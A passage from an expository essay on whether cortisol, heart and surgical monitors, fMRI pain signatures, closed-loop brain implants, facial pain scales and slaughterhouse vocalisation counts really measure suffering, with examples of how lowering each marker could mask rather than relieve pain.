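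In some experiments, social support reduced people's cortisol response but not the stress they reported. Frisch and colleagues describe one in which women whose partners massaged their shoulders before the Trier test had a smaller rise in cortisol than women who had no support, but reported just as much stress and anxiety. In another, volunteers took the test in groups of four. Cortisol rose less in groups that had first been encouraged to think of themselves as a team, even though nobody was allowed to talk, but these groups reported no less stress. In a third experiment, the volunteer and the panel wore T-shirts of the same colour and thought about what they had in common. A supportive panel then lowered the volunteer's cortisol, but not their reported stress.

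Support may have helped these people in some way that the questionnaires missed, and in at least one other experiment it reduced reported stress among men who felt secure in their relationships. But an employer who judged job interviews by the candidates' cortisol could hand out matching T-shirts and, without anyone lying or tampering with a sample, report an improvement even though the candidates felt as bad as before.

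### Heart, skin and surgical monitors

The heart responds to stress faster than cortisol does, and a wristband or chest strap can record heartbeats all day. Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. It usually falls under stress, as the sympathetic nerves become more active and the nerves that slow the heart become less active. Skin conductance depends on sweat. A device passes a tiny current between two electrodes on the skin, and the current flows more easily when the skin is damper.

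Neither measure is specific to unpleasant feelings. Weber and colleagues list other influences, including talking for both measures, posture and heart disease for the heart measures, and temperature for the skin measure. Slow breathing can raise heart rate variability within a minute or two, and may calm a person down, but it does not treat a source of pain such as a broken rib. Equally unpleasant experiences can also produce different physical responses. In *Social and physiological stress elicit divergent psycho-physiological dynamics and motor cortex activation*, volunteers rated the Trier test and a cold-water test equally stressful, at 4.4 out of 5 on average. Fifteen minutes later, heart rate and blood pressure were still raised after the Trier test but not after the cold-water test.

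Anaesthetists use similar signals to judge whether a patient under general anaesthesia needs more painkiller. One monitor, the Surgical Pleth Index, works from the clip on the patient's finger and calculates

SPI = 100 − (0.7P + 0.3H),

where P is the size of the pulse wave and H is the time between heartbeats, each rescaled to run from 0 to 100. When a surgeon cuts, sympathetic nerves narrow the blood vessels in the finger and speed up the heart, so P and H fall and the score rises. Other monitors use heart rate variability, the width of the pupil or several signals at once.

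All of these monitors track the body's reaction to nociception, which an unconscious patient doesn't feel as pain. Their scores also change for unrelated reasons. Blood loss and cold narrow the vessels in the finger, and an irregular heartbeat or a pacemaker can make the heart signal useless. A drug that slowed the heart enough to raise H by 30 points would lower the index by 9 points, even if the nerve signals from the wound stayed the same. In awake patients, the scores agree poorly with pain ratings.

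### Lowering the marker without relief

Drugs can act at several points in the stress response. Some block the adrenal glands' production of cortisol. Synthetic steroids act on the pituitary, which responds to them as it does to cortisol, by releasing less ACTH. *Glucocorticoid-Mediated Developmental Programming of Vertebrate Stress Responsivity* describes experiments in which one of these steroids shut down rats' production of ACTH. Beta blockers stop adrenaline from speeding up the heart. Ringgold and colleagues excluded people who took steroids or beta blockers from their study because their readings would have been hard to interpret.

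These drugs sometimes bring relief, as when a steroid eases a swollen joint or a beta blocker steadies a nervous violinist's hands. But the marker falls whether or not the person feels better. Blocking cortisol can also be dangerous, because people with too little of it may collapse when they are ill or injured.

Changing when samples are taken can also lower cortisol readings, and it is cheaper than using drugs. If a care home's residents average 12 units of cortisol at breakfast and 4 at bedtime, the home could report a fall of two-thirds just by moving its test from breakfast to bedtime. A farm could get low readings by sampling piglets immediately after castration, before their cortisol had time to rise.

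People can also game these measures by choosing when to take a sample and which hormone to report. Kovács and colleagues report that the breakdown products of cortisol in pigs' faeces peak 12 to 24 hours after a road journey, so a haulier who collected droppings at unloading would miss most of the effect. They also describe pigs kept in hot, uncooled rooms. The pigs' hair contained more cortisone, a close chemical relative of cortisol, but showed no detectable increase in cortisol itself. A farm that reported only hair cortisol could claim that the heat had done no harm.

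Prolonged stress can itself lower cortisol. Miller, Chen and Zhou (2007), in *If It Goes Up, Must It Come Down?*, pooled research on chronic stress and found that hormone activity is high when the stress begins and falls over time. Some of the daily-life studies in Weber's review point the same way. Parents without long-term caring responsibilities had a stronger rise in cortisol on the morning after a stressful day, but this effect was weaker in parents under chronic caregiving stress. The pooled hair studies show that cortisol often stays high while hardship lasts, so this decline is far from universal. Where it does occur, an inspector comparing this year's readings with last year's might mistake the effect of prolonged stress for an improvement at a farm or care home.

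### Why keep measuring them?

Measuring cortisol and heart rate doesn't require language, so researchers can do it in newborns, people with advanced dementia and animals. These measures work best for comparing groups in known conditions. According to Kovács and colleagues, a pig's cortisol rises detectably after 12 hours without food and much more after 24, and weaning raises it three- to fourfold within a day or two. A farmer could learn something about two ways of weaning piglets by sampling both groups in the same way at the same hour, but he would learn much less from a single pig's reading. In a survey of six farms, only 4 of 29 blood samples fell within the range most often cited as normal, and nobody could say whether the pigs were unusually stressed or the range was wrong. Kovács and colleagues conclude that cortisol can show where stress is elevated but can't serve as a diagnostic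 test on its own.

The markers can also reveal strain that people don't report. Braun, Theiler and colleagues (2021), in *Hormonal and Subjectively Perceived Stress of the Emergency Physicians*, studied 40 doctors who flew with rescue helicopters in Germany and Switzerland. On flying days, those who described themselves as less stressed tended to have more cortisol after waking. These doctors may have been playing down the strain, in a job where admitting to it could count against them, but the same correlation would appear if years of stress had blunted the cortisol response of the doctors who reported the most. Braun and colleagues also counted each doctor twice, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

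Braun and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared air-rescue doctors' working days with their days off. Cortisol and heart rate were clearly higher on working days, but the doctors' own reports of stress did not reflect this. Physical effort could explain part of the rise, and a doctor absorbed in a rescue may not feel bad at the time. An employer can't tell from the readings which of these explanations applies, but has a reason to ask the doctors again, perhaps with a promise that their answers won't affect whether they fly.

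## Can brain activity show that someone is suffering?

Cortisol and heart rate respond to what happens in the brain, so measuring the brain directly might get closer to the experience. Since 2013, researchers have been able to turn a brain scan into a pain score that very accurately distinguishes painful heat from harmless warmth. Surgeons have also implanted devices that use a patient's brain activity to detect pain and try to stop it. The rest of this section covers what these scores can miss and what happens when an implant acts on one all day.

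### How a pain signature works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in the activity of nerve cells. It divides the brain into tens of thousands of tiny blocks called voxels. To build a pain signature, researchers scan volunteers while a device on the skin gives them heat that is sometimes painful and sometimes only warm, and ask them to rate it. A computer program then looks for the set of weights, one per voxel, that best predicts the ratings from the scans. The score for a new scan is

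N = Σ wᵥaᵥ,

where aᵥ is how much the activity in voxel v changed during the heat, and wᵥ is the weight of that voxel.

Suppose a brain had three voxels, with weights of 2, 1 and −1. If their activity rose by 3, 2 and 1 respectively, the score would be 6 + 2 − 1 = 7. If it rose by 1, 2 and 3, the score would be 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The total increase is 6 in both cases, so the scores differ only because the activity is distributed differently across the voxels.

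The best-known pattern is the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS). In *An fMRI-based neurologic signature of physical pain*, Wager and colleagues (2013) found that it correctly identified at least 94% of scans taken during painful heat and wrongly flagged at most 6% of those taken during harmless warmth. It was less accurate at distinguishing physical pain from the pain of social rejection, identifying 85% of the physical pain scans but also flagging 27% of the rejection scans. With equal numbers of each, about a quarter of the flagged scans would come from people who were hurting only emotionally. Remifentanil, a powerful opioid, substantially lowered the NPS score.

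Later tests showed that the NPS also responds to pain from pressure and electric shocks, but not to upsetting pictures or to watching someone else in pain. Pain researchers want that specificity, but it makes the NPS a poor guide to suffering as a whole. A hospital that aimed only to minimise patients' NPS responses would have no reason to comfort someone who was grieving. Other researchers have built separate signatures for the distress of seeing unpleasant pictures and of hearing about other people's misfortunes, neither of which responds to physical pain.

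An optimiser could also lower the score without necessarily relieving pain. In the three-voxel brain, it could bring a score of 7 down to 0 by raising activity in the last voxel by 7 and leaving the other two unchanged. The NPS doesn't count activity outside the regions that earlier studies had linked to pain, so an optimiser could change anything there without affecting the score. Its accuracy in ordinary brains is weak evidence that it would be accurate in brains that somebody has altered to lower the score.

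### The placebo cream

Placebos lower reported pain without any active drug, so they can help show what a signature tracks. Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024), in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, scanned 392 people after putting the same cream on two patches of their skin. They told participants that the cream on one patch was a painkiller called Prodicaine and that the cream on the other had no effects. To make Prodicaine more convincing, they showed participants what they said were earlier volunteers' ratings and secretly used milder heat on the Prodicaine patch.

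In the scanner, both patches got the same levels of painful heat and pressure. Participants rated the heat about 30% lower on the Prodicaine patch and the pressure about 28% lower, though they had practised only with heat. The NPS did not fall for either. The heat results were 23 times as probable if the cream had no effect on the NPS as if it had one, and the pressure results 28 times. An earlier analysis of 20 studies, with 603 participants, did find that placebos lowered the NPS, but only by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.66 for pain ratings.

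Placebos did reduce another signature, the Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS), for both heat and pressure. Researchers had trained SIIPS to predict the part of people's pain ratings that neither the strength of the stimulus nor the NPS could explain. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that placebos work mainly through thought and emotion, not by reducing nociception.

If that is right, the participants may really have hurt less, since pain depends on how the brain interprets the signals that reach it. A sceptic could answer that they hurt just as much, but gave lower ratings because they believed the cream worked or wanted to please the researchers. The fall in SIIPS doesn't settle this, because SIIPS was trained on people's ratings and so may partly reflect how people choose a rating.

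A hospital that minimised pain ratings would keep using the cream whether it relieved pain or only masked it. A hospital that minimised the NPS would stop using the cream, reassurance and anything else that works through expectation. It couldn't improve its score by persuading patients to say they felt fine, but it might deprive them of real relief. A hospital that minimised SIIPS could again improve its score through persuasion.

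### Naproxen for a painful knee

If the NPS tracks nociception, a drug that reduces nociception should lower the NPS response. López-Solà, Pujol and colleagues tested this with naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, in 23 people with knee arthritis (*The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo*, 2022). They scanned each patient on three different days, once after naproxen, once after a placebo and once after no treatment. During each scan, they pressed painfully on the patient's worse knee 11 times, for ten seconds each time.

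| Treatment before the scan | Average NPS | Average SIIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 102 |
| Placebo | 2.47 | 108 |
| Naproxen | 2.05 | 102 |

The NPS was 17% lower with naproxen than with the placebo, but only 3% lower than with no treatment, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the comparison with the placebo, López-Solà and colleagues tested only for a fall, and a standard test for a change in either direction would have narrowly missed significance. A version of the signature limited to regions that become more active as a stimulus gets stronger gave a slightly clearer result. SIIPS hardly changed. In a separate group of 27 patients, 120 days of placebo pills had no detectable effect on either signature.

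A health service that ranked painkillers by the NPS would therefore need much larger trials than this one, or it would often pick a drug that had scored well by chance. It would probably also favour strong opioids over milder treatments, because the NPS doesn't measure sedation or addiction. López-Solà and colleagues propose using such signatures alongside patients' reports, for example to check early in development that a drug acts on the intended process. That seems safer, since a company could drop a drug that failed the check but would still need patients to say that a drug had helped.

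### Is there a pain matrix?

Most of the regions in the NPS belong to what researchers have called the pain matrix. These include the thalamus, which relays signals from the body, the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch, and the insula and anterior cingulate, which many researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. Painful stimuli reliably activate these regions, and their activity often increases with reported pain. Some researchers have therefore treated this activity as evidence of pain, even in patients who were barely conscious.

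That inference works only if nothing else activates the same regions. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks* (Cascella, Siano and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that striking but painless stimuli can produce similar activity, and that people born unable to feel pain have about as much activity in these regions as other people do. The review also describes a study in which a painful stimulus activated 18 of 20 adult pain regions in newborns, and cites this as a reason to give babies proper pain relief. Babies should have it, but the scans are weak evidence that they feel pain if the same regions are active in people who don't.

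Much of the activity may reflect how strongly a stimulus grabs attention. Liang, Su and colleagues (2019) argue in *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* that the early tests of the NPS did not rule this out. Those tests compared painful heat with gentle warmth, which is less striking, and with photographs and rejection, which don't involve a sensation on the skin. A hospital that measured pain by the total activity in these regions might lower its scores by making injections less startling, even if they hurt just as much.

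Liang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They gave 14 volunteers in Oxford painful laser pulses on the foot and painless electrical taps, tones and flashes of light, then compared only painful and painless stimuli that were equally striking. They also used scans of 51 volunteers in Tianjin who had felt laser pulses and taps, matched for intensity. In both groups, a program trained on the scans could still distinguish painful from painless stimuli. The regions therefore carry some information about pain, though it is spread across them and mixed with information about intensity.

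That information may not concern suffering. In a further experiment, volunteers rated laser pulses and taps of equal intensity as about equally unpleasant, so the program may have detected the quality that makes a sensation painful rather than how bad it felt.

### A man without the regions

At 28, a man known as Roger survived a herpes infection of the brain that destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala, a region involved in emotion. If the unpleasantness of pain depended on these regions, Roger should have felt little of it. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) asked him, at 55, to keep his hand in water at 0°C for as long as he could, once on each of four days. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him whether the water would be cold or warm. Because he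 had severe amnesia, the researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds.

Roger pulled his hand out of the cold water after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His pain rating reached the maximum of 10 in three of the four cold trials and 8.7 in the other, but stayed close to zero in warm water. In two of the cold trials he rated how unpleasant the pain was rather than how intense, and those ratings tended to peak even faster. His face, voice and bodily stress responses also indicated pain.

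The healthy men were younger, at 29 on average, and one patient can't show how most brains work. Roger's thalamus and somatosensory cortex were also largely intact, and the rest of his brain had had 27 years to adapt. Still, his case is strong evidence that a person can suffer intensely with almost none of the insula, anterior cingulate or amygdala. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that these regions may help regulate pain, which would explain why Roger's pain seemed excessive. Surgeons have cut into the anterior cingulate to relieve the distress of pain, but in the only two studies that tested such a patient with painful heat or cold, the patient's ratings went up. A pain score based on these three regions would be near zero for Roger whether or not his hand was in the ice water.

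### A thermostat for pain

Most pain signatures are based on brief pain in healthy volunteers. *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic Pain* describes fMRI evidence that the patterns of brain activity in chronic pain don't overlap with those that a painful stimulus evokes. Researchers who want to treat chronic pain have therefore begun looking for a separate biomarker in each patient.

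In deep brain stimulation, a device in the chest sends electrical pulses to electrodes in the brain. Doctors mainly use it for Parkinson's disease. American regulators briefly approved it for chronic pain about 40 years ago, but withdrew approval because it didn't help some patients and its benefits faded in others. Those older devices ran continuously or on a schedule. A closed-loop device also records from the brain, and stimulates only when the recordings suggest that the patient is in pain.

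Prosky, Cagle and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Closed-Loop Strategies for Deep Brain Stimulation*, explain how their team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) sets up such a device. At first it only records, for between one and 12 weeks, while the patient reports pain several times a day. The researchers then look for features of the recordings that change with the reports, such as the strength of brain waves at 4 to 8 cycles per second. They combine one or more features into a score. With two features, f₁ and f₂, it is

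L = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are the ones that best separate high pain from low. The device starts stimulating when L has stayed above a threshold for a set time, and stops when L has stayed below it. If the researchers set the threshold at the median of past scores, they can expect the device to be on about half the time. The method needs pain that varies, because a patient whose pain never changed would give them nothing to compare. The team accepted only patients whose pain fluctuated.

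The device follows a fixed rule, but the researchers try different electrode sites, currents and thresholds and keep the ones that work best. Together, the device and the researchers form an optimiser that uses the patient's pain biomarker as its signal.

*Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain* reports the results of the UCSF trial. Six people with severe nerve pain that other treatments had not relieved spent ten days in hospital with temporary electrodes in their brains. Stimulation eased the pain of five, who then received permanent implants. They later received both real and sham stimulation without knowing which was which. Real stimulation worked better, and the benefit lasted up to three and a half years.

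Accounts differ on how well the implant worked. The Oman Observer's *Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise* (2025, first published in The New York Times) reports that average daily pain fell by about 60%, with almost no benefit from the sham. Lindell's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* reports that pain intensity fell by 50% with real stimulation and rose with the sham. Patients also took 18% more steps with real stimulation and 1% more with the sham. The surgery carried risks. One patient had an infection that forced doctors to remove the device on one side of her brain, and another had trouble speaking for several months.

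These results are good evidence of relief, because the researchers judged success by what patients reported and how far they walked, not by the biomarker. But they are weaker evidence that the biomarker tracks pain, because nobody compared the implants, which were on between 7% and 55% of the time, with implants that ran continuously or at random. Patients might have done as well if the stimulation had come at other moments. Prasad Shirvalkar, who led the trial, told the newspaper that it showed the personalised approach could help people but was "not proof that it's necessary".

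Another group, at Stanford University, has since tried similar mapping in three people with severe facial pain. According to Origo's *Megtalálhatják a fájdalom ellenszerét az agyban* (2026), one got no significant relief from any setting. Two improved, and the one who has received a permanent implant still felt better after a year.

### How the thermostat could fail

Stimulation can alter the biomarker without altering the pain. Suppose a patient's biomarker reads 2 when the pain is low and 6 when it is high, and the device starts stimulating above 4. If the pulses add 3 points of electrical noise, the reading will be 5 even after the pain has eased, so the device will never switch off. Prosky and colleagues prevent this by setting a second, higher threshold below which the device switches off, or by measuring the stimulation and subtracting it from the score. They also warn that a biomarker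 chosen from recordings without stimulation will be unreliable once stimulation begins.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If the pulses lowered the biomarker from 6 to 3 without changing the pain, the device would switch off as though it had worked. It would switch on again when the biomarker rose, and its log would record repeated successes. This would be masking, and a program that chose the current only by its effect on the biomarker could easily select such a setting. The UCSF team guards against this by turning the stimulation on and off and asking patients when their pain changes.

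Stimulation can also change experience in ways that a pain biomarker is not designed to detect. *Musical Hallucinations in Chronic Pain* describes a patient whose musical hallucinations returned when doctors stimulated her anterior cingulate. Her average pain rating was 8.67 before the hallucinations returned and 8.50 afterwards.

Biomarkers can drift as well. The contact between an electrode and the surrounding tissue changes over time, and the brain's own signals can change too. If the patient's readings gradually shrank by a third, severe pain would register as 4 instead of 6 and no longer trigger the device. A doctor who looked only at the readings would think the patient was improving. Prosky and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold from time to time, which again means asking the patient. It took about a year to get one UCSF patient's biomarkers to trigger his device reliably.

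*Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* (Leriche, Wozny and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the trial, is partly reassuring about drift. It compared recordings from the five patients' temporary electrodes with recordings from the permanent ones, which surgeons put in between 19 and 88 days after removing the first set. In all 17 brain regions checked, the frequency of the main brain wave stayed within one cycle per second of its earlier value. But the study used only recordings made when patients gave the same pain rating, and at least a minute after any stimulation. It therefore shows that the background signal is stable, but doesn't show that the signal's relationship to pain stays the same during months of treatment.

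The biomarker also inherits the faults of the reports that researchers use to find it. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar implants for psychiatric conditions. In a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, participants tended to make recordings when their symptoms were mild and skip them when their symptoms were bad. A pain biomarker built from such data would be based on few examples of the worst pain. In a study of binge eating, the biomarker also appeared during sleep. If a patient's pain gets worse through the day and she reports it only at breakfast and bedtime, the program may learn to recognise tiredness. If she plays down her pain to please her doctors, the program will learn to treat some of her bad hours as good ones.

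### Compulsive self-stimulation

Some earlier patients controlled the stimulation themselves. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986; quoted in Mind Hacks, *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, 2008) describes a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain who had an electrode in her thalamus and a dial to control the strength of the current. The stimulation gave her erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged to have her access limited, but always demanded the stimulator back soon afterwards. Over two years she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and became almost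 completely inactive.

A pain rating would have recorded little of this harm, and a brain scan might have suggested that she was getting better. Before stimulation, the right side of her brain used less glucose than the left. The current raised glucose use on both sides and removed the difference. Her constant use of the device does not prove that she enjoyed it. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an earlier study of two patients, found that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

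A closed-loop device would have adjusted the current without her turning a dial, but she might still have influenced it. If she had craved stimulation while researchers were collecting her pain reports, she would have had a reason to report severe pain whenever she wanted more. The researchers might then have built a device that detected craving rather than pain.

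## What do cries, faces and movement reveal?

The researchers who built the pain implants had to keep asking their patients how much pain they were in. Newborns, mice and people with advanced dementia can't answer that question, so carers and vets watch their faces, listen for cries and note how they move. These signs are easy to observe, and trained observers often agree about them. But anything that makes a patient or an animal quieter will lower the pain score, whether or not it relieves pain.

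### Reading a human face

Researchers describe facial expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks them down into 44 small movements called action units. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) lists the ones that go with pain: lowered brows, raised cheeks or tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, an open mouth, and eyes closed for more than half a second. Coders need about 100 hours of training, and can take two hours to code one minute of video.

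*Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* gives a formula, devised by Prkachin and Solomon, that turns most of these movements into a single score:

Pain = brows + max(cheeks, eyelids) + max(nose, lip) + eyes closed.

Coders rate each movement from 0 to 5, except eye closure, which they score 0 or 1, so the maximum total is 16. A patient with brows at 2, cheeks at 1, eyelids at 3, upper lip at 2, no nose wrinkling and open eyes would score 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 7.

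The face shows pain only some of the time. In *Brain mechanisms associated with facial encoding of affective states* (2023), Kunz, Chen and colleagues applied painful heat to volunteers' legs for two minutes at a time. The volunteers rated it 78 out of 100 on average, but their faces showed pain only about 30% of the time, in bursts of around five seconds. A nurse who glanced once at such a patient would miss the pain about 70% of the time. Even three well-spaced glances would miss it about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). People in general probably show pain even less often, because Kunz and colleagues excluded volunteers whose faces hardly reacted. Lautenbacher and colleagues excluded 44 of 126 people for a similar reason.

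Mild pain is even harder to see. *Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating* describes an experiment in which observers judged that most people who rated their pain below 30 out of 100 were in no pain.

Part of the explanation may be that the brain holds expressions back. When the faces of Kunz's volunteers showed pain, parts of the prefrontal cortex, which helps to restrain behaviour, were less active. Lautenbacher, Horn-Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Alcohol-Induced Disinhibition of Facial Responses to Pain*, tested this idea by giving 41 people alcoholic and placebo drinks on different days. After the stronger drink, they grimaced more at painful heat but rated it no worse. They also became worse at suppressing an automatic eye movement, and those who worsened most tended to show the biggest increase in grimacing.

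If a facial pain score can rise because a child inhibits their expressions less, and not because the pain is worse, then hiding pain can presumably lower the score. *A child in pain* describes how children learn to suppress signs of pain unless the pain is serious. A children's ward that gave out stickers for brave faces might therefore lower its pain scores without relieving any pain.

People can also fake a pained expression. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes two experiments in which human observers tried to tell real expressions of pain from faked ones. The observers were right 55% and 49% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, while computer programs were right 85% and 88% of the time. Both experiments tested faked pain, so they don't show that a program could detect hidden pain.

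### Babies and people with dementia

Nurses can't spend two hours coding a minute of video, so they use short checklists. For babies and young children, one of the best known is FLACC, which stands for face, legs, activity, cry and consolability. The nurse gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total of up to 10. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment of Postoperative Pain* lists several others, including N-PASS, a scale for newborns that covers sedation as well as pain. Sedation matters because a heavily sedated baby may score zero for pain by lying still. *Artificial Intelligence for Infant Pain Detection* adds that results on these scales depend on the observer.

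PAINAD, a scale for people with advanced dementia, works much like FLACC. Its five items are breathing, sounds of distress, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled, and a total of 2 or more out of 10 indicates pain. PainChek, a newer phone and tablet app, scans the face for three seconds to look for nine signs of pain. The carer then ticks any of 33 other signs, such as groaning or resisting care. Each sign counts for one point, and a total of 7 to 11 means mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate and 16 or more severe. Facial signs alone can therefore indicate mild pain at most.

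*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) compared PainChek with PAINAD in 63 people with dementia at two London hospitals. The tools' scores correlated at 0.53 when patients were resting and 0.79 after they had moved. At rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients and PainChek in 14% of assessments, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A hospital that switched from PAINAD to PainChek could therefore report that pain at rest had fallen by almost two-thirds without changing anyone's treatment.

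Sampson and colleagues conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable. Two observers who used it independently on resting patients chose the same category 78% of the time. That sounds impressive, but they put most patients in the "no pain" category, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when observers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.15, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 74% of the time. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone falls into one category, and an alternative statistic gave 0.76. The observers broadly agreed about who seemed comfortable, but only four of the 120 assessments at rest indicated moderate or severe pain, which is too few to show whether observers would agree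 about the patients who most need help.

The result also depends on when patients are assessed. PainChek indicated at least mild pain in 33% of assessments after patients had moved, more than twice the rate at rest. A care home could lower its reported pain rate by assessing residents only while they were lying still.

### Grimace scales

In 2010 Jeffrey Mogil's group at McGill University adapted facial coding for mice. Weaver, in *Mice pull pained expressions*, describes how experts on human faces compared video frames of mice before and after an injection of acetic acid, which causes belly pain. They found five signs of pain: tightened eyes, a bulging nose, bulging cheeks, ears pulled back and a change in the whiskers. Observers score each sign from 0 to 2. Observers who didn't know when a photo was taken could tell whether the mouse was in pain 72% of the time, and more than 97% of the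 time with high-definition cameras. Larger doses of an irritant produced stronger grimaces, and morphine reduced them.

Researchers have since made similar scales for rats, rabbits, sheep, cats, horses and other mammals. They still disagree about how specific the scales are to pain. The pain researcher Lars Arendt-Nielsen told Weaver he was not convinced that Mogil's group had ruled out fear. *The Utility of Grimace Scales for Practical Pain Assessment in Laboratory Animals* (Mota-Rojas, Olmos-Hernández and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that picking mice up by the tail, which they dislike but may not find painful, can raise their scores. Anaesthetics can also raise scores, and nausea may affect the eyes. Sensitivity to fear and nausea is a problem for a vet choosing a painkiller, but not for someone measuring suffering in general.

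Grimaces can also disappear while pain continues. According to *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents*, they often fade within hours or a couple of days, so a laboratory that waited until the third day to take photos might find none. Brain damage can also reduce grimacing. When Mogil's group destroyed part of the insula in four mice, the mice grimaced less after the acid injection, but their bellies contracted as often as before. The mice may have minded the pain less, or their faces may have stopped showing it. The first explanation can't be assumed, because Roger still found ice water unbearable after losing 90% of his insula.

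Grimace scores can also depend on who is in the room. Mota-Rojas and colleagues describe experiments in which mice and rats grimaced less when a man was present, but not when a woman was. This is probably because the smell of men frightens rodents, and stress can dull pain. If so, a laboratory could lower its grimace scores by having a man stand near the cages, and the animals would be in less pain but more afraid.

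### How accurate are automated systems?

A camera can film an animal without frightening it. In *GrimACE*, Sturman, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) built a dark box that films a mouse for ten minutes. One program picks out clear frames, another finds the face and a third scores the five signs. The scores correlated with a human expert's at 0.87. They had trained the scoring program on expert scores, so the correlation shows that it imitates an expert well but doesn't show that the expert is right about the pain.

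The box detected a change that ordinary checks missed. In the first experiment, staff checked the posture, coat, movement and wounds of 15 mice after brain surgery, and every mouse scored as normal on every measure. But their grimace scores rose after surgery, peaked at the four-hour check and were still slightly raised two days later. Some mice had received an opioid along with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. They moved around more than the others four hours after surgery, which is a known side effect of opioids in mice, and weighed less over the next few days. A laboratory that judged recovery by activity might have concluded that these mice were recovering best.

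Accuracy varies widely between species and tests. *Faces of time* reports 94% for an automated mouse scale that only had to decide whether pain was present. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology* reports about 77% for programs that measured particular points on cats' faces, and about 65% for programs that learned from whole images. *Clinical interpretation of body language and behavioral modifications to recognize pain* gives 60% for goats. *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment* reports about 91% for an infant version of PainChek used on babies having vaccinations. An injection causes brief, obvious pain, so that figure may not apply to a premature baby who has been ill for weeks.

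Adults are not necessarily easier to assess. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* describes a program that was right 73.2% of the time when distinguishing the strongest heat in a standard set of videos from no pain. The commercial software that Lautenbacher and colleagues tested in 2022 found only about a third of the facial movements that human coders had recorded, and did worse on middle-aged faces than on young ones. Earlier tests, which mostly used young actors posing in good light, had produced more encouraging results.

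Even a very accurate system can raise many false alarms when few people are in pain. Suppose ten of a care home's 100 residents are in pain, and a program is right about 90% of those in pain and 90% of the rest. It will flag nine of the ten residents in pain, but also nine of the other 90, so half of its warnings will be false. A manager could raise the threshold to get fewer warnings, but the first residents the program stops flagging might include people who are in pain and have less expressive faces.

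### When silence is not comfort

Predators tend to pick out weak animals, so prey animals have reason to hide an injury. McLennan and Mahmoud (2019), in *Development of an Automated Pain Facial Expression Detection System for Sheep*, say that sheep usually try to conceal illness, and that farmers with large flocks have little time to look for subtle signs. A lame ewe may walk almost normally while a person and a dog watch her.

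A sufferer may also go quiet from exhaustion, as when a baby who has screamed for hours has no strength left to continue. Others stop reacting because it has never helped. In the 1960s the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. Later they put these dogs and others in a box where jumping over a low barrier would end the shock. The other dogs quickly learned to jump, but most of the dogs from the first experiment gave up and endured the shocks. This became known as learned helplessness. An observer who measured distress by counting attempts to escape would have concluded that the helpless dogs were less distressed than the others.

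A cry is therefore stronger evidence that someone is suffering than silence is that they are comfortable. A measure based on cries can still do a lot of good if the people trying to lower it can't easily silence the sufferers.

### Counting bellows in slaughterhouses

Temple Grandin, an animal scientist at Colorado State University, developed a measure of this kind for cattle. She watched 1,125 cattle at six slaughterhouses as workers moved them towards the stunning box, and recorded whether each one made a sound (Grandin, 1998, *The feasibility of using vocalization scoring as an indicator of poor welfare*). Of these, 112 did, all but two of them just after something unpleasant, such as a jab from an electric prod, a slip, a failed stun or too much pressure from a restraint. At one plant, workers were using the prod on 90% of the cattle, and 32% vocalised. When the excessive prodding stopped,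 the share that vocalised fell to 12%. At another plant it fell from 12% to 3%.

Restaurant companies began auditing the slaughter plants that supplied them in 1999, scoring vocalisation among other things. Grandin's *Auditing and Scoring of Vocalization of Cattle and Pigs at Slaughter Plants* reports that an average of 7.7% of cattle vocalised in a 1996 survey, 2.4% in the first year of audits, and 1.7% in plants with at least three years of audits. A plant now fails if more than 3% of its cattle vocalise, or more than 5% if it holds their heads still.

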